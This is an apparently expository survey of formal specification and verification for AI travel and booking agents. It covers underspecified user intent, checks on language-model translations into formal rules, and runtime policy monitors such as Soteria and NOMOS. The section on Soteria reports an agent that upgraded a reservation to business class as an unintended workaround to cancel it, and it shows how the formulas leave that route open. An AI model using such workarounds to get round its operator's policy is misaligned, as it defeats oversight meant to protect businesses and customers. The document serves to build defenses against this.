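Suppose someone adds the constraint $\text{decent}(h)$ to the traveler's specification, where $h$ now stands for the hotel, but never defines "decent". The solver may give an undefined predicate any meaning that makes the formulas true, just as it may give a variable any value that does. It can therefore return "sat" with H1, the hotel rated 2.1, and an interpretation in which H1 is decent. The constraint excludes nothing, even though it looks like a safeguard.

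Somebody could define a decent hotel as one rated at least 4, which a solver can compute, but that definition is only a stand-in for the traveler's own judgment and can differ from it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travelers and nine travel agents, and had the travelers try two AI planning tools in the summer of 2024. One traveler selected "nature" as an interest and got beaches, which he didn't regard as nature. Another asked for short trails and got biking trails. A third knew what kind of hotel she wanted but couldn't translate it into keywords or filters. The tools are old now, but a newer model wouldn't change what these travelers meant by their words.

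More effort does help. For example, one of the travel agents asks clients who mention hiking whether they mean paved paths or dirt tracks through the mountains. A language model can read a hotel's description and reviews and label it decent or not, and current models would probably do this reasonably well. The solver can then prove that the AI agent books only hotels labeled decent. But whether the label is right is still a matter of judgment, which a richer formal language wouldn't settle.

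### Facts the tools don't report

A requirement can be perfectly clear and still depend on a fact that no field records, as with the hotel on a dangerous street. Let $d(x)$ be the record that the booking tools return for a trip $x$. If two trips have the same record, every specification treats them alike:

$$d(x) = d(y) \quad\text{implies}\quad (x \in S \;\leftrightarrow\; y \in S)$$

Suppose two hotels match in price, rating and every other recorded field, but one is above a nightclub. The traveler would accept a trip with the quiet hotel and refuse the same trip with the noisy one. A specification that uses only the recorded fields must accept both trips or reject both, so $S$ cannot equal $I$, however skilled its author or expressive its language.

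Better data removes this cause one attribute at a time. To study how travelers trade one quality against another in requests from TravelPlanner, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, first had to add attributes worth trading, such as a flight's on-time rate, to every option. A full set of attributes would be large. *UserBench* (2025), a test environment for agents that serve users, draws on around a hundred distinct preferences, such as king-sized beds, across flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants.

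Sometimes the relevant fact is recorded, but not in a field that a constraint could use. In the study by Sun and colleagues, a mother looking through a filtered list of supposedly child-friendly restaurants rejected one because a reviewer had called it the noisiest restaurant they had ever been to. A language model could use such reviews to fill in a "noise" field. The data would be imperfect, but that is usually better than having none. The field would still be empty for restaurants with no reviews.

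### Preferences that appear only with the options

The mother with the noisy restaurant had begun with only a general idea of a child-friendly place, which became a definite objection to noise when she read the review. Another traveler in the same study said, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask."

Zhang and colleagues studied one common form of this. A traveler asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. After seeing what is available, she would gladly take one rated 3.3 if the meals were much cheaper. With $r$ for the rating and $m$ for the average price of a meal in dollars, her real requirement is closer to

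$$r \ge 3.8 \;\lor\; (r \ge 3.3 \,\land\, m < 30)$$

The user couldn't have typed this requirement in advance, because the lowest rating she would accept depends on which restaurants are available. The requirement also contains an "or", whereas a specification usually lists conditions that must each hold separately. A solver can handle the "or" without difficulty.

To measure the effect, the researchers built 88 travel requests, each with a simulated user. A hidden formula scores every possible plan for each user, so the researchers know exactly which plans that user would accept. They then gave the same planner different specifications. With the original request, it found an acceptable plan for 12% of the users. Dropping all the stated preferences lowered this to 8%, while adding one trade-off like the one above to the original request raised it to 55%.

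The original specifications were both too strict and too loose. When plans the user clearly liked or disliked are given more weight, the specifications admitted less than 1% of the plans she would accept, and only about an eighth of the plans they admitted were acceptable. They were presumably too loose because each contained only three conditions, one of them the budget, and left everything else about the plan open. Even the specifications with the added trade-off admitted more unacceptable plans than acceptable ones by the same weighted measure.

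Showing the user plans worked better than asking her questions. One agent showed her plans outside her stated request, and its final specifications scored 15.0 out of 100 for how well they matched the acceptable plans. Another agent, with the same language model and the same limit on feedback, asked about her preferences first and scored 5.3. Both scores are low, but even the specifications with the trade-off already written in scored only 21.5.

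These users were simulated, and their preferences never changed. Zhang and colleagues checked the simulation with 20 people, who chose between plans on behalf of a described traveler. The majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the participants split evenly in the last. However, the researchers acknowledge that real users may form or change their preferences as they look at options. If a user already has a preference but hasn't noticed it, showing her plans can bring it out. If she forms the preference only when she sees the plans, a specification written beforehand will lack it, no matter how carefully someone interviews her.

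### The cost of writing everything down

Economists and lawyers studied the same problem in contracts long before AI agents existed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. An ideal contract would specify what each side owes the other in every possible circumstance, but real contracts almost never do. The paper's example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the agreement doesn't state these exceptions.

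Some of the reasons they collect match causes described above. People fail to think of every circumstance, and some circumstances can't go into a contract because a court couldn't observe or verify them, much as a checker can't observe noise that no field records. But they also list a reason that has nothing to do with ignorance. The parties may know perfectly well that a clause is missing and decide that it isn't worth the trouble. In the simplest version, if a problem has probability $p$ and would cost the user $L$, and covering it costs $c$, then writing the constraint is worthwhile only when

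$$pL > c$$

This condition fails quickly for a 600-dollar trip. Going through a hundred preferences at ten seconds each would take the traveler about 17 minutes. Those preferences also form 4,950 pairs, any of which might involve a hidden trade-off, and asking about every pair would take almost 14 hours. The professional travel agents interviewed by Sun and colleagues send out intake forms, but clients often leave them incomplete or ignore them.

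Language models have made one part of $c$, the effort of writing constraints, very small. A model can write a hundred plausible constraints in under a minute, although each is another chance to mistranslate something. The user still has to spend time on questions only she can answer, such as whether she minds a shared bathroom. More effort would prevent some of these omissions, but it would often outweigh the harm they cause, which is why it is right to leave out the sea monster.

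Leaving a matter open can also be sensible when better information will arrive later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this planned renegotiation. Travelers do something similar when they leave an afternoon free until they know the weather.

Another reason on their list is strategic. A party who knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet because raising it would reveal something to his disadvantage. They doubt that this carries over neatly to a designer and her machine, who don't bargain with each other. Travel, though, involves third parties such as hotels. A hotel next to a building site has little reason to want a "construction noise" field on the booking page, so some data is probably missing because the people who have it prefer not to share it.

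Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification in AI is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They write about reward functions, the numerical scores designers use to train agents, but their reasons apply at least as well to a list of constraints a traveler types on her phone.

### Is a complete specification impossible?

Some specifications can be complete. Sorting a list of whole numbers, for example, takes only two conditions: the output is in increasing order, with equal numbers allowed side by side, and every number occurs in it exactly as often as in the input. For the input 3, 1, 3, the only output that meets both conditions is 1, 3, 3.

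| Conditions | Some outputs they admit |
|---|---|
| In order | the empty list; 5; 1, 3; 1, 3, 3 |
| and containing the same numbers as the input | 1, 3; 1, 1, 3; 1, 3, 3 |
| and with each number occurring as often as in the input | only 1, 3, 3 |

For every input, exactly one output satisfies both conditions, and it is the one the user wants. So $S = I$, and a proof that a program meets this specification also proves that its output is always what the user wants.

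None of the causes above applies to sorting. The solver has the entire input and output, so no relevant fact is missing. "Sorted" has a public definition that doesn't depend on who is asking. Nothing outside the list can make a correct answer wrong, and users don't realize, on seeing the sorted list, that they wanted something else.

Small changes to the task bring the problems back. If the user sorts hotels by price, two hotels may cost the same, and the two conditions don't determine which comes first. The specification also covers only the output, so a program can satisfy it however slowly it runs. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 (1, 2, 3, 4) or dropping both (1, 3, 4). Either reading can be completely specified, but the user has to say which one she meant.

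A complete specification for a trip isn't always impossible either. For the nine trips in the earlier example, "R3 with H2" is one. More generally, if there are finitely many options, if any two that the user would judge differently have different records, and if she has settled preferences, then a formula that simply lists the acceptable options is complete. Zhang and colleagues have such a formula for each of their simulated users. A plan $x$ is acceptable when it meets the user's one absolute requirement and

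$$U(x) \ge \tau$$

where $U$ is the hidden score and $\tau$ is the lowest score she accepts. They could write it because they had invented the user.

For a real traveler, someone would have to discover $U$ or have her judge the options one by one. Once she had judged them all, she would have found her trip and wouldn't need the specification. If two different hotels share a record, or her preferences haven't formed yet, no complete formula exists. So a trip can't have a complete specification when the data leaves out something the traveler cares about, or when someone has to write the specification before she has seen what is available. Most real trips meet one or both of these conditions.

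Neither condition affects every part of a trip. Whether the charges total less than 600 dollars, or whether one flight lands before the next takes off, depends only on numbers in the record and on definitions that everyone shares. An engineer can specify those parts as completely as a sorting algorithm.

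## Can anyone check that the formal rules mean what the user meant?

For the parts of a trip that can't be specified completely, someone still has to compare the formal rules with what the traveler wants. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) explains why a program can't do this alone. The paper considers a user who describes a task in English to a language model, which writes the code. It treats her intent as the set of programs she would be happy with, and nobody can directly test whether a program belongs to that set. The user knows what she wants but can't read the code, and a computer that analyzes the code has only her description to compare it with, which has no formal meaning.

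They add that the set may be undecidable, meaning that no procedure could correctly sort every program into "in" or "out". That may be true, but the main obstacle is that the computer doesn't have the right procedure, even when a short one exists. The traveler with 600 dollars would accept exactly one of nine trips, and a one-line procedure could recognize it.

However clever, an algorithm that sees only the request and the specification can't always tell whether the specification matches the user's intent. Suppose a student types the same request as the traveler but would take any trip within the budget. The specification $f + 2h \le 600$ matches her intent but not the traveler's. The algorithm gets identical inputs in the two cases, so it must return the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the two users. If it knew more about each user, it could guess better, but only the user could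 confirm the guess. Councilman and colleagues therefore conclude that the user has to check the specification herself, and they regard this as a property of the problem rather than a design choice in their system.

Researchers have developed several partial checks that compare the specification with a stand-in for the user's intent, such as her written request, a set of tests or her reaction to examples.

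### How often do language models translate correctly?

Dantas and colleagues report in their survey that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard formal language for planning problems. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a study that was two years old when the survey appeared. It contains 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL files about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training, and Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, scored 34.2% after the researchers trained it on the task.

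Their study is still useful because it separates valid syntax from correct meaning. The traveler's budget can illustrate the difference, where $f$ is the price of the route and $h$ is the price of one of the two hotel nights.

| Formula | What is wrong with it | What detects the error |
|---|---|---|
| $f + 2h \le$ | It is unfinished | A parser |
| $f + 2h \le 600$ and $f \ge 700$ | No trip can satisfy it | A solver |
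| $f + h \le 600$ | It counts only one night | Neither |
| $f + 2h \le 600$ | Nothing | |

The third formula allows all nine trips in the earlier example, including the one that costs 700 dollars. Most of GPT-4o's errors were of this kind. A parser could read 96.1% of its files, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but about 70% of the files passed both automatic checks and were still wrong.

Zuo and colleagues could measure this because they had a correct file for every description, which a real user doesn't have. Their program turns the correct file and the generated file into graphs of objects and facts, adds the facts that each goal implies but doesn't state, and tests whether the graphs match apart from the objects' names. The 24.8% figure understates how well GPT-4o understood English. Many errors came from declaring types for objects in domains that don't use types, and accuracy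 rose considerably when the researchers ignored those declarations.

Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on about 60 Planetarium problems each, with up to two rounds of automatic repair. The table shows how many of the final files had the right meaning.

| Model | Without an example | With one worked example |
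|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The two strong models each got at least 93% right on the first attempt, so repair added little to their scores. With only 60 problems, a true error rate of a few percent could easily go unnoticed, but the 24.8% figure is clearly out of date for the best models.

People who write informally can also get good translations. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested how well six models translate goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. Every model got more than 92% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96%. Ambiguous wording caused some of the failures.

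Problems that involve times and quantities are closer to travel but harder to assess. On 60 such problems, at least 93% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed every automatic check that Rosa and colleagues applied, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. A mismatch doesn't prove an error, because two different files can describe the same problem. Still, the researchers describe failures in which the file leaves out what the planner should minimize, which in a travel request could be the price.

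A small error rate adds up over a long request. If a model translates each requirement correctly 96% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all of ten requirements right only about two thirds of the time. Human-checked collections of specifications also contain errors. Amster and colleagues mention a benchmark for verified programs whose creators read the specifications by hand and found about a tenth of them too weak and another sixth poorly translated.

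All these percentages measure agreement with a description that already contains everything the correct file needs. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that much of their benchmark text closely follows the structure of the PDDL file and is far from open-ended user language. A model could score 100% on such a benchmark and still give the traveler a specification that omits the hotel rating.

### Restating the rules without seeing the request

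A simple way to look for mistranslations is to ask a language model whether the formal rules match the request. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini this way and checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. It was right in 13 cases, about as often as random guessing would be. It accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

Amster and colleagues point to a problem that can affect better models than GPT-4.1 mini, which is weak by now. When the context indicates that a specification is supposed to be about sorting, a model tends to interpret the formal text that way, even if the text requires something weaker. Their tool, claimcheck, avoids this by dividing the work between two models.

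In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. Under the formal contract, the result must equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which in Dafny is every element except the last.

1. One model sees the contract but not the requirement, and describes the contract in plain English. It writes that the result contains all elements except the last.
2. Another model, the judge, compares this description with the requirement. It reports that the contract removes the wrong end of the array.

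To test claimcheck, they collected 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement in four formal languages. Many of the faulty pairs came from editing correct ones, so a judge might have scored well just by noticing which statements looked edited. They prevented this by also rewriting 1,029 correct statements without changing their meaning. The score, called macro recall, is the average of two shares:

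$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of faithful statements accepted} + \text{share of faulty statements rejected})$$

A judge that accepted everything would score 50%. The comparison included a single model call given both texts, and the same call also given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
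| Single call with the list | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| claimcheck | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught a smaller share of the faulty statements than the single call with the list did, 88.4% against 95.9%. The lower catch rate matters if the aim is to stop bad specifications, because a missed error harms the user more than an unnecessary question does.

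Hiding the requirement from the first model seems to help. When that model was shown the requirement, the share of errors caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. But the extra step may be unnecessary with a strong judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of claimcheck that also showed it the formal statement scored within about a point of the single call with the list. In an earlier comparison by other researchers, which Amster and colleagues cite, the direct method did better.

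The benchmark is also fairly easy. In Isabelle and Rocq, more than 80% of the faulty statements are simply the opposite of the correct one. Every item is a single short contract or theorem, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on a company policy with sixty rules that refer to each other.

### Formalizing the same text in two languages

The model can also formalize the request many times and keep the most common result. This fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 formalizations of the task described earlier, finding the last position at which a list drops. The faulty formula that always accepts −1 came up 8 times and the correct one 5 times, so a vote would have chosen the faulty one.

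They try to prevent repeated mistakes by making the model express the same requirement in two languages with different building blocks. They call these contrapuntal languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The method has four steps.

1. The language model writes a number of formulas for the task in ordinary logic. Some of them may be wrong.
2. An algorithm cuts these formulas into fragments, which become the vocabulary of two new languages. With a solver's help, it chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every original formula, but never with the same structure.
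3. The language model formalizes the task separately in each language.
4. A solver tests whether the two results are equivalent. The method accepts a specification only if they are.

In the list example, both languages contain the fragment of the correct formula that prevents −1 from always being accepted. The faulty formula breaks into different fragments in each language, so the model is less likely to assemble it in both.

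Dai and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Their method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and by 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with the best alternative. They also ran buggy programs against the accepted specifications that admitted all the reference answers. On HumanEval+, these specifications rejected 98.6% of the buggy programs, while those from the best alternative rejected 92.8%. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, at 96.2% against 78.3%.

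The errors in the two languages are less likely to coincide, but they still can if the text suggests the wrong reading and the model adopts it in both. When the results differ, the cause may be an ambiguous text, so the disagreement is a good reason to ask the user what she meant.

### Rules that the user can read

If the user has to be the judge, she needs rules she can understand. Councilman and colleagues built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a tool that configures servers. It uses a formal language that resembles English. For example, the request to move a file becomes

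`move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`

The word "remote" matters because Ansible runs on one computer, the controller, and changes others. A request to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean a copy within the remote machine, from the controller to the remote machine, or from the remote machine to the controller. The researchers intended the first reading, but all six language models they tried wrote code for the second. In the formal language, the user can see which reading she is approving.

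A user may be able to read a formal query but lack the technical knowledge to check it. For example, the Python library numpy has the package name `python3-numpy` on the Debian operating system, and a user who doesn't know this could approve a wrong name. Astrogator therefore keeps the plain name "numpy" in the query and gets the package name from a database. Whoever maintains the database then has to check the package name instead of the user.

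Once the user approves the query, a verifier tests whether the generated program satisfies it. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures don't measure how well people judge whether the query matches their intent, and the researchers left the translation from English into queries for later work.

They deliberately allow the query to leave details unspecified. A request to create a file usually doesn't mention its owner or who may read it. A program that copies a code repository may install Git first or assume that it is already installed. If the user had to state all of this, she would need to know in advance which assumptions a program might make, and she would be more likely to approve a query that doesn't match her intent.

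Instead, the verifier can compare the finished program with the query and list what the program does that the query didn't specify. It might report that the program installs Git or makes a particular user the owner of the file. The user then decides whether she agrees. The idea is promising, but the evaluation accepted every program that satisfied the query, without showing any users the list.

### Tests and deliberately wrong answers

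A specification can also be tested in much the same way as a program. Lahiri proposes two measures for this. Both use a set $T$ of tests, each consisting of an input $i$ and a correct output $o$. The specification $S$ should accept every correct output:

$$\text{for every } (i, o) \in T:\quad S(i, o) \text{ is true}$$

It should also reject wrong ones. To measure this, a program replaces each correct output $o$ with altered versions $o'$ and computes

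$$\frac{\text{number of altered outputs for which } S(i, o') \text{ is false}}{\text{number of altered outputs}}$$

Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it passes the first test and "complete" if it rejects the altered outputs. Dai and colleagues use the two words the other way round. The first test detects specifications that are too narrow, and the second detects those that are too wide.

The earlier specification for the common elements of two lists shows how the second measure works. It accepts any result that has no repeats and contains only elements found in both lists. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. Suppose a tester tries four altered results.

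| Altered result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepts | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| 2, 3, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 5 | rejects | rejects |

The original specification scores 50%. The corrected version also requires the result to include every element found in both lists, and it scores 100%. Lahiri applied such measures to a collection of specifications that people had labelled by quality, and found three wrong labels and two specifications that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent.

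A specification can also be tested on buggy programs instead of altered outputs. Lahiri reports an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs. That is useful but leaves most undetected. AlphaVerus, a system that Amster and colleagues describe, tries to write a worthless program that trivially satisfies the specification. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak.

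Running tests can also catch errors that a reader misses. Amster and colleagues cite a study in which a language model used as a judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that an executable test had caught.

The measures depend on the tests. Someone has to supply correct outputs, and the altered ones should resemble mistakes that people or programs make. For many tasks, an altered output may also be acceptable. If a test lists one hotel as correct and the alteration substitutes another that is just as good, a specification that accepts both is not too wide. A program can count the altered outputs that a specification accepts, but it can't determine which of them the user would object to.

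### Showing the user concrete cases

Examples are often easier to judge than formulas. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, has a language model write several candidate programs and possible tests. It prioritizes inputs on which the candidates produce different outputs. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each test, and the system discards the candidates that conflict with her answers.

Suppose a user asks TiCoder for code that returns the elements two lists share. TiCoder prompts her to say whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. She says no because she wants each shared element only once. Her answer settles an ambiguity she may not have noticed in her request, and she can give it without reading any code or logic.

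In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less mentally demanding. They still misjudged about one program in six, and the study was small and used short programming tasks. Other systems do something similar for rules about the order of events. Amster and colleagues mention one that shows the user sequences of events that fit one reading of her requirement but not another.

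### Can any of these methods find a missing hotel rating?

The traveler with 600 dollars wants a hotel rated at least 4, but her request mentions only the budget. Read correctly, the request allows seven of the nine trips, and her specification, $f + 2h \le 600$, allows the same seven. A method that compares the request with the specification will therefore find no mismatch, even though neither matches her intent.

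With claimcheck, the first model would write something like "the flight and two nights cost at most 600 dollars". The judge would compare this with the request and correctly confirm the match. Contrapuntal languages would fail too, because both formalizations come from the same request. The two languages also take their vocabulary from the model's first attempts, so if none of those attempts mentions a rating, neither language is likely to be able to express one.

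Some of these systems exclude unstated requirements on purpose. Rosa and colleagues instruct their generator not to add requirements that the description doesn't imply, and their critic not to speculate about hidden intent. This is sensible, since a critic that invented requirements would reject many correct translations. But even a critic that followed these instructions perfectly would approve a specification that allows the hotel rated 2.1.

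Even if the query were readable, the traveler probably wouldn't notice that it leaves out hotel ratings. She would see only a correct line about her budget, and she would have to think of ratings herself, which she didn't do when she typed the request.

Showing her concrete trips works better. If the agent shows her R1 with H1 for 310 dollars and the display includes the rating of 2.1, she will refuse it, and the agent can ask why. The example reveals the missing requirement because it contains information about the hotels that her request did not. This fits the earlier result from Zhang and colleagues, whose agent learned more about simulated users by showing them plans than by asking about their preferences.

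Whether she notices the problem depends on which trips she sees. Three of the seven admitted trips use H1, so one trip chosen at random would reveal the problem with probability 3/7 (about 43%), and two different trips would do so with probability 5/7 (about 71%). TiCoder's way of choosing examples wouldn't help here, because it looks for cases on which the candidate specifications disagree. If every candidate contains only the budget, they all admit the same trips. To find an omission, the agent should show her trips that all pass but differ as much as possible.

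A solver could do this more systematically by finding the lowest and highest value of each recorded field among the trips that the specification admits. For the budget alone, the result would be:

| Field | Range among admitted trips |
|---|---|
| Total price | 310 to 560 dollars |
| Hotel rating | 2.1 to 4.6 |
| Time to change planes | 35 to 90 minutes, or no change |

The traveler would see at once that her rules allow a hotel rated 2.1 and a 35-minute connection, without having to think of either requirement first. The Atlanta group in the earlier example would also have seen that their constraints allowed a taxi ride of more than 17 hours. But if the list had a hundred fields, many users would approve it without reading it.

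The list of choices that Councilman and colleagues propose is shorter because it describes only the selected outcome. For R1 with H1, it would include the low rating, since the request left the hotel open. If the agent happened to select H2, the list would show a rating of 4.3 and the traveler would approve, even though the rating requirement would still be missing. That does no harm for this one booking, but for a company policy governing thousands of bookings, approving one good trip reveals very little about the others.

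Altered outputs can also provide a warning that constraints may be missing. Suppose the traveler has already approved R3 with H2, and a program treats the other eight trips as altered versions of it. The budget constraint rejects only two of them, so it scores 25%. Adding the rating constraint raises the score to 62.5%, the connection constraint to 87.5% and the travel advisory to 100%. The calculation assumes that all eight other trips are wrong, which is true for the traveler. But the student would take any trip within the budget, so 25% is the right score for the student's rules. Someone still has to show the user the trips that pass and ask whether they are acceptable.

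Asking her about trips can fail too. After she has added the rating and the connection time, the cheapest remaining trip is R2 with H2, which takes her through the city under an advisory. If the display has no field for advisories and she doesn't know about this one, she will approve the trip.

Neither the traveler nor the booking data provides the knowledge needed to find this omission. A language model could supply it if someone asked what a typical traveler might object to about the trip, instead of whether the rules match the request. Its answers would be guesses, and the tests by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that models often miss requirements most people would consider obvious. But the traveler can immediately answer a question such as "Do you mind changing planes in a city under a travel advisory?", even though she would never have thought to write the rule.

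## What do today's policy checkers for agents prove?

A company that lets an agent change bookings usually already has a written policy. Several research groups have built policy checkers, programs outside the agent that turn such a policy, or the user's own request, into formal rules and block actions that break them. Some of these checkers let no violations through in tests. How much this helps a traveler depends on what people formalized and what the software established about it.

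Four systems show the range of today's policy checkers. *Soteria*, discussed earlier, verifies a whole plan against a company's policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a written policy into checks on individual tool calls. VeriSafe Agent, described in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues), formalizes the user's instruction to an agent that operates phone apps. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy as a program and then verifies the program.

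| | Soteria | NOMOS | VeriSafe Agent | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes formal | Company policy and tool descriptions | Company policy | One user instruction | A security request |
| Who writes the formal version | A language model, with corrections by the researchers | A language model, using conditions that people programmed | A language model, using app states that developers defined | A language model |
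| What the software establishes in advance | Every path through the plan obeys the rules | Each rule is able to work | The rules are well formed | The policy program meets its formal conditions |
| What it checks at run time | Each tool call | Each tool call | Each action in the app | Each action |
| A main assumption | Tools behave as described | Each condition means what the policy's sentence means | Developers defined every state that matters | A language model reads the agent's data correctly |

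### Soteria: a proof about the plan and a monitor for the calls

*Soteria* takes its main example from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy allows this within 24 hours of booking, among other cases, but only if the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip yet. The rule about flown segments becomes a formula over the record of tool calls:

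$$\text{for every cancellation } c \text{ there is a flown check } k:\quad k \prec c \;\land\; \text{id}(k) = \text{id}(c) \;\land\; \text{result}(k) = \text{true}$$

Here $k \prec c$ means that $k$ happened before $c$, and the result is true if nobody has flown. Suppose the language model proposes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the result is at most 24, cancel. Otherwise, refuse.

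The plan never checks for flown segments, though it sounds sensible. The verifier follows each path and keeps an imaginary log of its calls. The log for the path that ends in a cancellation contains no check for flown segments, so the formula is false. The planner gets an error message that identifies the rule, then has eight attempts to repair the plan before any tool runs.

The progress check tests whether the plan could get stuck. Step 3 passes because every number is either at most 24 or greater than 24. If the plan had said to cancel below 24 hours and refuse above 24, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have left the agent with no next step, and the verifier would have rejected the plan.

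With GPT-5.4-mini as the planner, 65 of 68 plans passed verification. But the agent that carries out the plan is also a language model, and it may make different calls from those planned. *Soteria* therefore uses a monitor to check the same formulas before each call and block any call that would violate one. The researchers tested the parts by adding them one at a time on the 50 airline tasks, again with GPT-5.4-mini.

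| Version | Tasks completed without a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 |
| With a library of verified sub-plans | 50% | 12 |
| With the monitor | 60% | 0 |

Only the monitor brought the violations down to zero, and it doesn't prove anything. It checks whether the required calls are in the record, without using a solver. Verifying the plan is still useful for steps that are required after an action. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't enforce this by blocking the write, but the verifier can reject a plan that leaves out the read.

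The count of zero violations shows that enforcement works, but it can't show that the formulas capture the policy. A language model drafted the 24 airline formulas, and the researchers spent a few hours checking them against the policy clause by clause. Later, while auditing the results, they corrected some formulas and added missing ones. They then counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor will score zero almost by construction.

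One case in *Soteria* shows how policy checkers can fall short. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. An agent without a checker upgraded one of them to business class, because business-class bookings can be cancelled, and then cancelled both without checking whether any segments had been flown. *Soteria* describes the upgrade as an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but its monitor would have blocked the cancellations only until the agent checked for flown segments.

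Neither of the two formulas about cancellation forbids the upgrade. An agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm that nobody has flown, and cancel. The record would then show a business-class booking, which satisfies both formulas. The five formulas about changing a reservation also allow the upgrade if the customer pays with a card from her profile.

The airline might not even object. The original run received full credit on the benchmark, which grades the final state of the database, so the benchmark's designers may have considered the upgrade legitimate. Two groups of careful readers seem to have understood the same policy differently, and a perfect conformance score doesn't show which is right.

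### NOMOS: how much of a written policy becomes rules?

Yu and colleagues use a much simpler kind of rule. Each rule either forbids certain tools while one condition holds or requires that condition to hold before the agent may use them. People programmed 34 conditions for three τ²-bench domains. A small open language model, Gemma 4 26B, reads each sentence of the policy and picks a condition and the tools it should apply to. The model does this five times, and a majority vote determines which rules to keep.

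At run time, the checker decides in microseconds without calling a language model. It takes facts only from tool results and what the user typed, so it ignores an agent's mere claim that the user agreed to a change.

The compiler found candidate rules in 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. A section counts even if only one of its sentences produced a candidate, so the share of the text that became enforceable is probably lower. The airline policy ended up as 10 rules and the retail policy as 5. Most of the other candidates were duplicates from the five readings, but 29 of the 79 airline candidates and 7 of the 53 retail candidates had a structural defect.

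The worst defect came from a sentence in the retail policy that required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. Another candidate rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

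NOMOS finds such defects with simple comparisons. It has a table of which tools can make each condition true, and if a rule blocks one of those tools, the compiler removes that tool from the rule. When Yu and colleagues ran a separate compilation without any of the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A much larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake, so the checks would still be necessary with a better translator.

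The checks establish that a rule can work, but not that it is correct. The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but it allows basic economy passengers to change their cabin if they keep their flights. NOMOS compiled the sentence into a rule that blocks every use of the tool for changing flights and cabins on a basic economy booking. In an audited sample, all 15 calls this rule blocked were attempts to change only the cabin. Some may have broken other parts of the policy, but this sentence did not justify blocking them.

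*Soteria* formalized the same sentence for the same benchmark. Apart from the required lookup, its published formula allows a change if

$$\text{cabin} \ne \text{basic economy} \;\lor\; \text{new cabin} \ne \text{cabin}$$

This correctly allows the cabin changes that NOMOS blocks. But as printed, it also allows a single call that upgrades the cabin and moves the passenger to different flights, which the policy seems to rule out. So the two teams formalized the same six-word sentence differently, and probably neither version matches the policy.

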